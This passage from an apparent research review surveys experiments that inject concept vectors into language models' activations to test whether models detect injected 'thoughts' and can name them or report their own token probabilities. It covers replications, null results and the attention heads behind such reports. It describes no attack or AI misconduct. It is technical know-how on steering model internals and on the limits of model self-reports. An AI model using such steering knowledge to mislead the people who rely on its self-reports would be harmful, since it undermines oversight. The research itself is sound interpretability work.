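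The factual controls in *Latent Introspection* could hide an effect on the odds of "yes" as large as the one on the question about injection, because percentage points barely register changes to very small probabilities. On the question about injection, "yes" rose from 0.8 to 39.9 percent, which multiplies its odds by about 82. If a factual question started with a "yes" probability of 1 in 100,000, multiplying its odds by 82 would raise it to only 0.08 percent, and the factual questions with an obvious answer moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. On questions that models often get wrong, where such an effect would be visible, the injection moved the answers by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions by more than it moved the answers about injection.

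Other results fit the disturbance account less well. Without the explanatory document, the same injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by only about 1.5, although the model started from an even more confident "no". If injections simply weakened confident answers, the odds should have risen at least as much as they did with the document. Random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by an average of only 0.24 percentage points across 16 prompting conditions, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors. A general disturbance also carries no information about which item on a shuffled list to choose.

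Lederman and Mahowald accept that models detect injections but doubt that they detect the content. They tested 821 concepts on two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9 percent of coherent replies, and Llama in 31.7 percent. Neither reported one when there was no injection. But they named the right concept in at most about 14 percent of coherent replies. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple", and most of the others were also common, concrete and pleasant things with no apparent relation to the injected concept.

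Lederman and Mahowald ran two further experiments that separated detecting an injection from identifying the injected concept. In the first, they replaced the model's "Ok" in the first turn with the name of the concept. This improved both models' identification of the concept much more than their detection of the injection, and it caused no false alarms when nothing was injected. In the second, they switched off the steering just before Qwen began to answer. Qwen still detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Correct names also tended to come later in a reply than wrong ones. On their account, the model first detects something unusual and then guesses the concept, and continued steering sometimes pushes the guess towards the right word.

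The shuffled-list result in *Latent Introspection* seems to contradict this, since the injected concept affected the answer after steering had stopped. Lederman and Mahowald object that the result shows only that the effects of steering persist in the cache, and that the model need not have recognised them as an injected thought. *Latent Introspection* concedes the point and claims only that the injected representation persists and that later processing uses it to answer. In the prompting condition where the model's answers carried the most information about which concept was injected, the model detected injections no better than chance. The other experiment found that the model could detect an injection but could report little about its content.

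A model may not need to recognize the stored number as a fact about its own past to answer the question about "Rhône". If it read 0.10 from a retained trace, its report would be correct either way. But the stored content would have to reach the answer, and in these experiments much of it disappeared in the last layers.

### Replications and null results

The detection result has been hard to reproduce consistently. One independent attempt on Llama 3.1 405B had no successes in 400 trials, where success meant detecting the injection and immediately naming the right concept in coherent text. This may be due more to the test than to the model, because the test used compressed weights and only two concepts, which it injected in layers 70 to 100 of 126. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results on the same model by injecting at layer 30, and at layer 70 the model detected only 4.3 percent of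 injections.

In August 2026, Ferrara ran a much larger test, altering the computation of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asking them whether anything had changed. Their answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The test was precise enough to rule out an advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points, so a lack of data can't explain the failure. Ferrara's probe could detect the alterations from the activations, so the information was present in the models but did not reach their answers.

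In November, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues reported mixed results for six models that process images. When asked about injected thoughts while shown a blank image, Gemma-3-27B detected and named the injected concept in 34.7 percent of trials, with 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. When the prompt asked only for the first word that came to mind, the same injection produced the concept in 3.3 percent of trials, so asking about injected thoughts raised the rate well above that of steering alone. None of the other models clearly did better than under steering alone. Gemma's success rate fell to 2.7 percent when the image showed an unrelated object. Real conversations are full of other content, so tests with a blank image may overstate how often a model would detect an injection in practice.

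Failure at one setting doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed a sentence in the first layer, the base model located it 89.6 percent of the time. When they disturbed it in layer 6, accuracy fell to 37.7 percent. Testing only layer 6 would have made the same model look much less capable.

Small models can also succeed at a similar task. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed models ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the altered token or say "none". Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. On average over six sets of labels, Qwen3-4B found the right position in 54 percent of the injected trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 44 percent and Gemma-3-12B in 66 percent. These figures are higher than they would be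 for concepts in general, because the researchers selected concepts that had worked well in earlier trials. When they injected random vectors of the same size instead, accuracy was below chance.

Zou and colleagues also identified attention heads that produce the report. A group in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, influences whether the model reports any change. One or two router heads in a later layer help select the position it reports. At the end of the prompt, the router heads attend more strongly to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected this attention to the token after a different candidate, the model most often gave that candidate's label, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. Suppressing the gate heads' response made the model more likely to answer "none", even when the router heads still carried information about the position.

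This is the clearest evidence in these studies of how a report can draw on the cache. At the report position, particular attention heads retrieve information about an earlier disturbance, and other heads control whether the model reports it. These gate heads may also help explain the null results, since a model could have information about a change and still answer that nothing had happened. But the task only requires the model to locate the change, not to identify what the injected vector represented or how it affected the next-token distribution.

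### From a concept to a probability

Together, these experiments make it likely that some models' answers about earlier text depend on stored states that can't be inferred from the text. These states can carry a topic or concept, which the models can sometimes use to claim a word, reject an answer or choose from a list. To report a next-token probability, a model would need more than the ability to use a topic or concept in these ways.

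The answers are too coarse to show whether a model can recover its earlier probabilities. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Did you mean to say that?" for every word to which it gave a probability of at least 1 percent, and "no" for the rest. It would correctly answer "no" for "bread" after a sentence about a clock. In the river example, it would answer "yes" for "Loire", "Seine" and "Rhône" alike, although their probabilities were 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10. Even if every answer were correct, the answers would not show that the model could tell these values apart. Similarly, the probability of the verdict "prefilled", which falls from 0.99 to 0.01, measures how likely the model is to give that verdict, not the model's estimate of how likely the answer was.

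None of these studies compared a model's report with the next-token probability that the altered state had produced. With small changes, the intention experiment could do this. Researchers would inject "bread" at several strengths, record the word's probability at the predicting position, and ask the model to estimate that probability. If the recorded probability rose from 0.001 to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, they could check whether the model's estimates rose with it. If the estimates did not, stronger associations with bread could explain the model's willingness to claim the word.

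A distribution also includes the probabilities of alternative tokens, while a vector for "bread" identifies only one concept. Nobody asked the models what else they might have said or how likely it was, so the studies had no equivalent of the question about "Seine" in the proposed river experiment. That question tests whether a model reads the distribution or only has stronger associations with one word.

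The results are hard to extend to ordinary predictions because the injections were so large. Rubin and colleagues added vectors four times as long as the typical activation. In the experiments of Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Gemma usually failed to detect a vector one tenth as long as the activation it altered. The stored states behind probabilities of 0.10 and 0.55 for "Rhône" might differ by less than that. But training exposes models to such natural differences and never to injected vectors, so they might detect a small natural difference more easily than an injected one of the same size.

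Asking for a number could also reveal information that a yes-or-no question misses. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Ferrara tested, gave the same answer about whether anything had changed in every trial that could be scored. But the confidence it reported in that answer was lower when Ferrara had altered its computation, and this confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. That is a weak signal of a general disturbance, and it doesn't measure the probability of a word.
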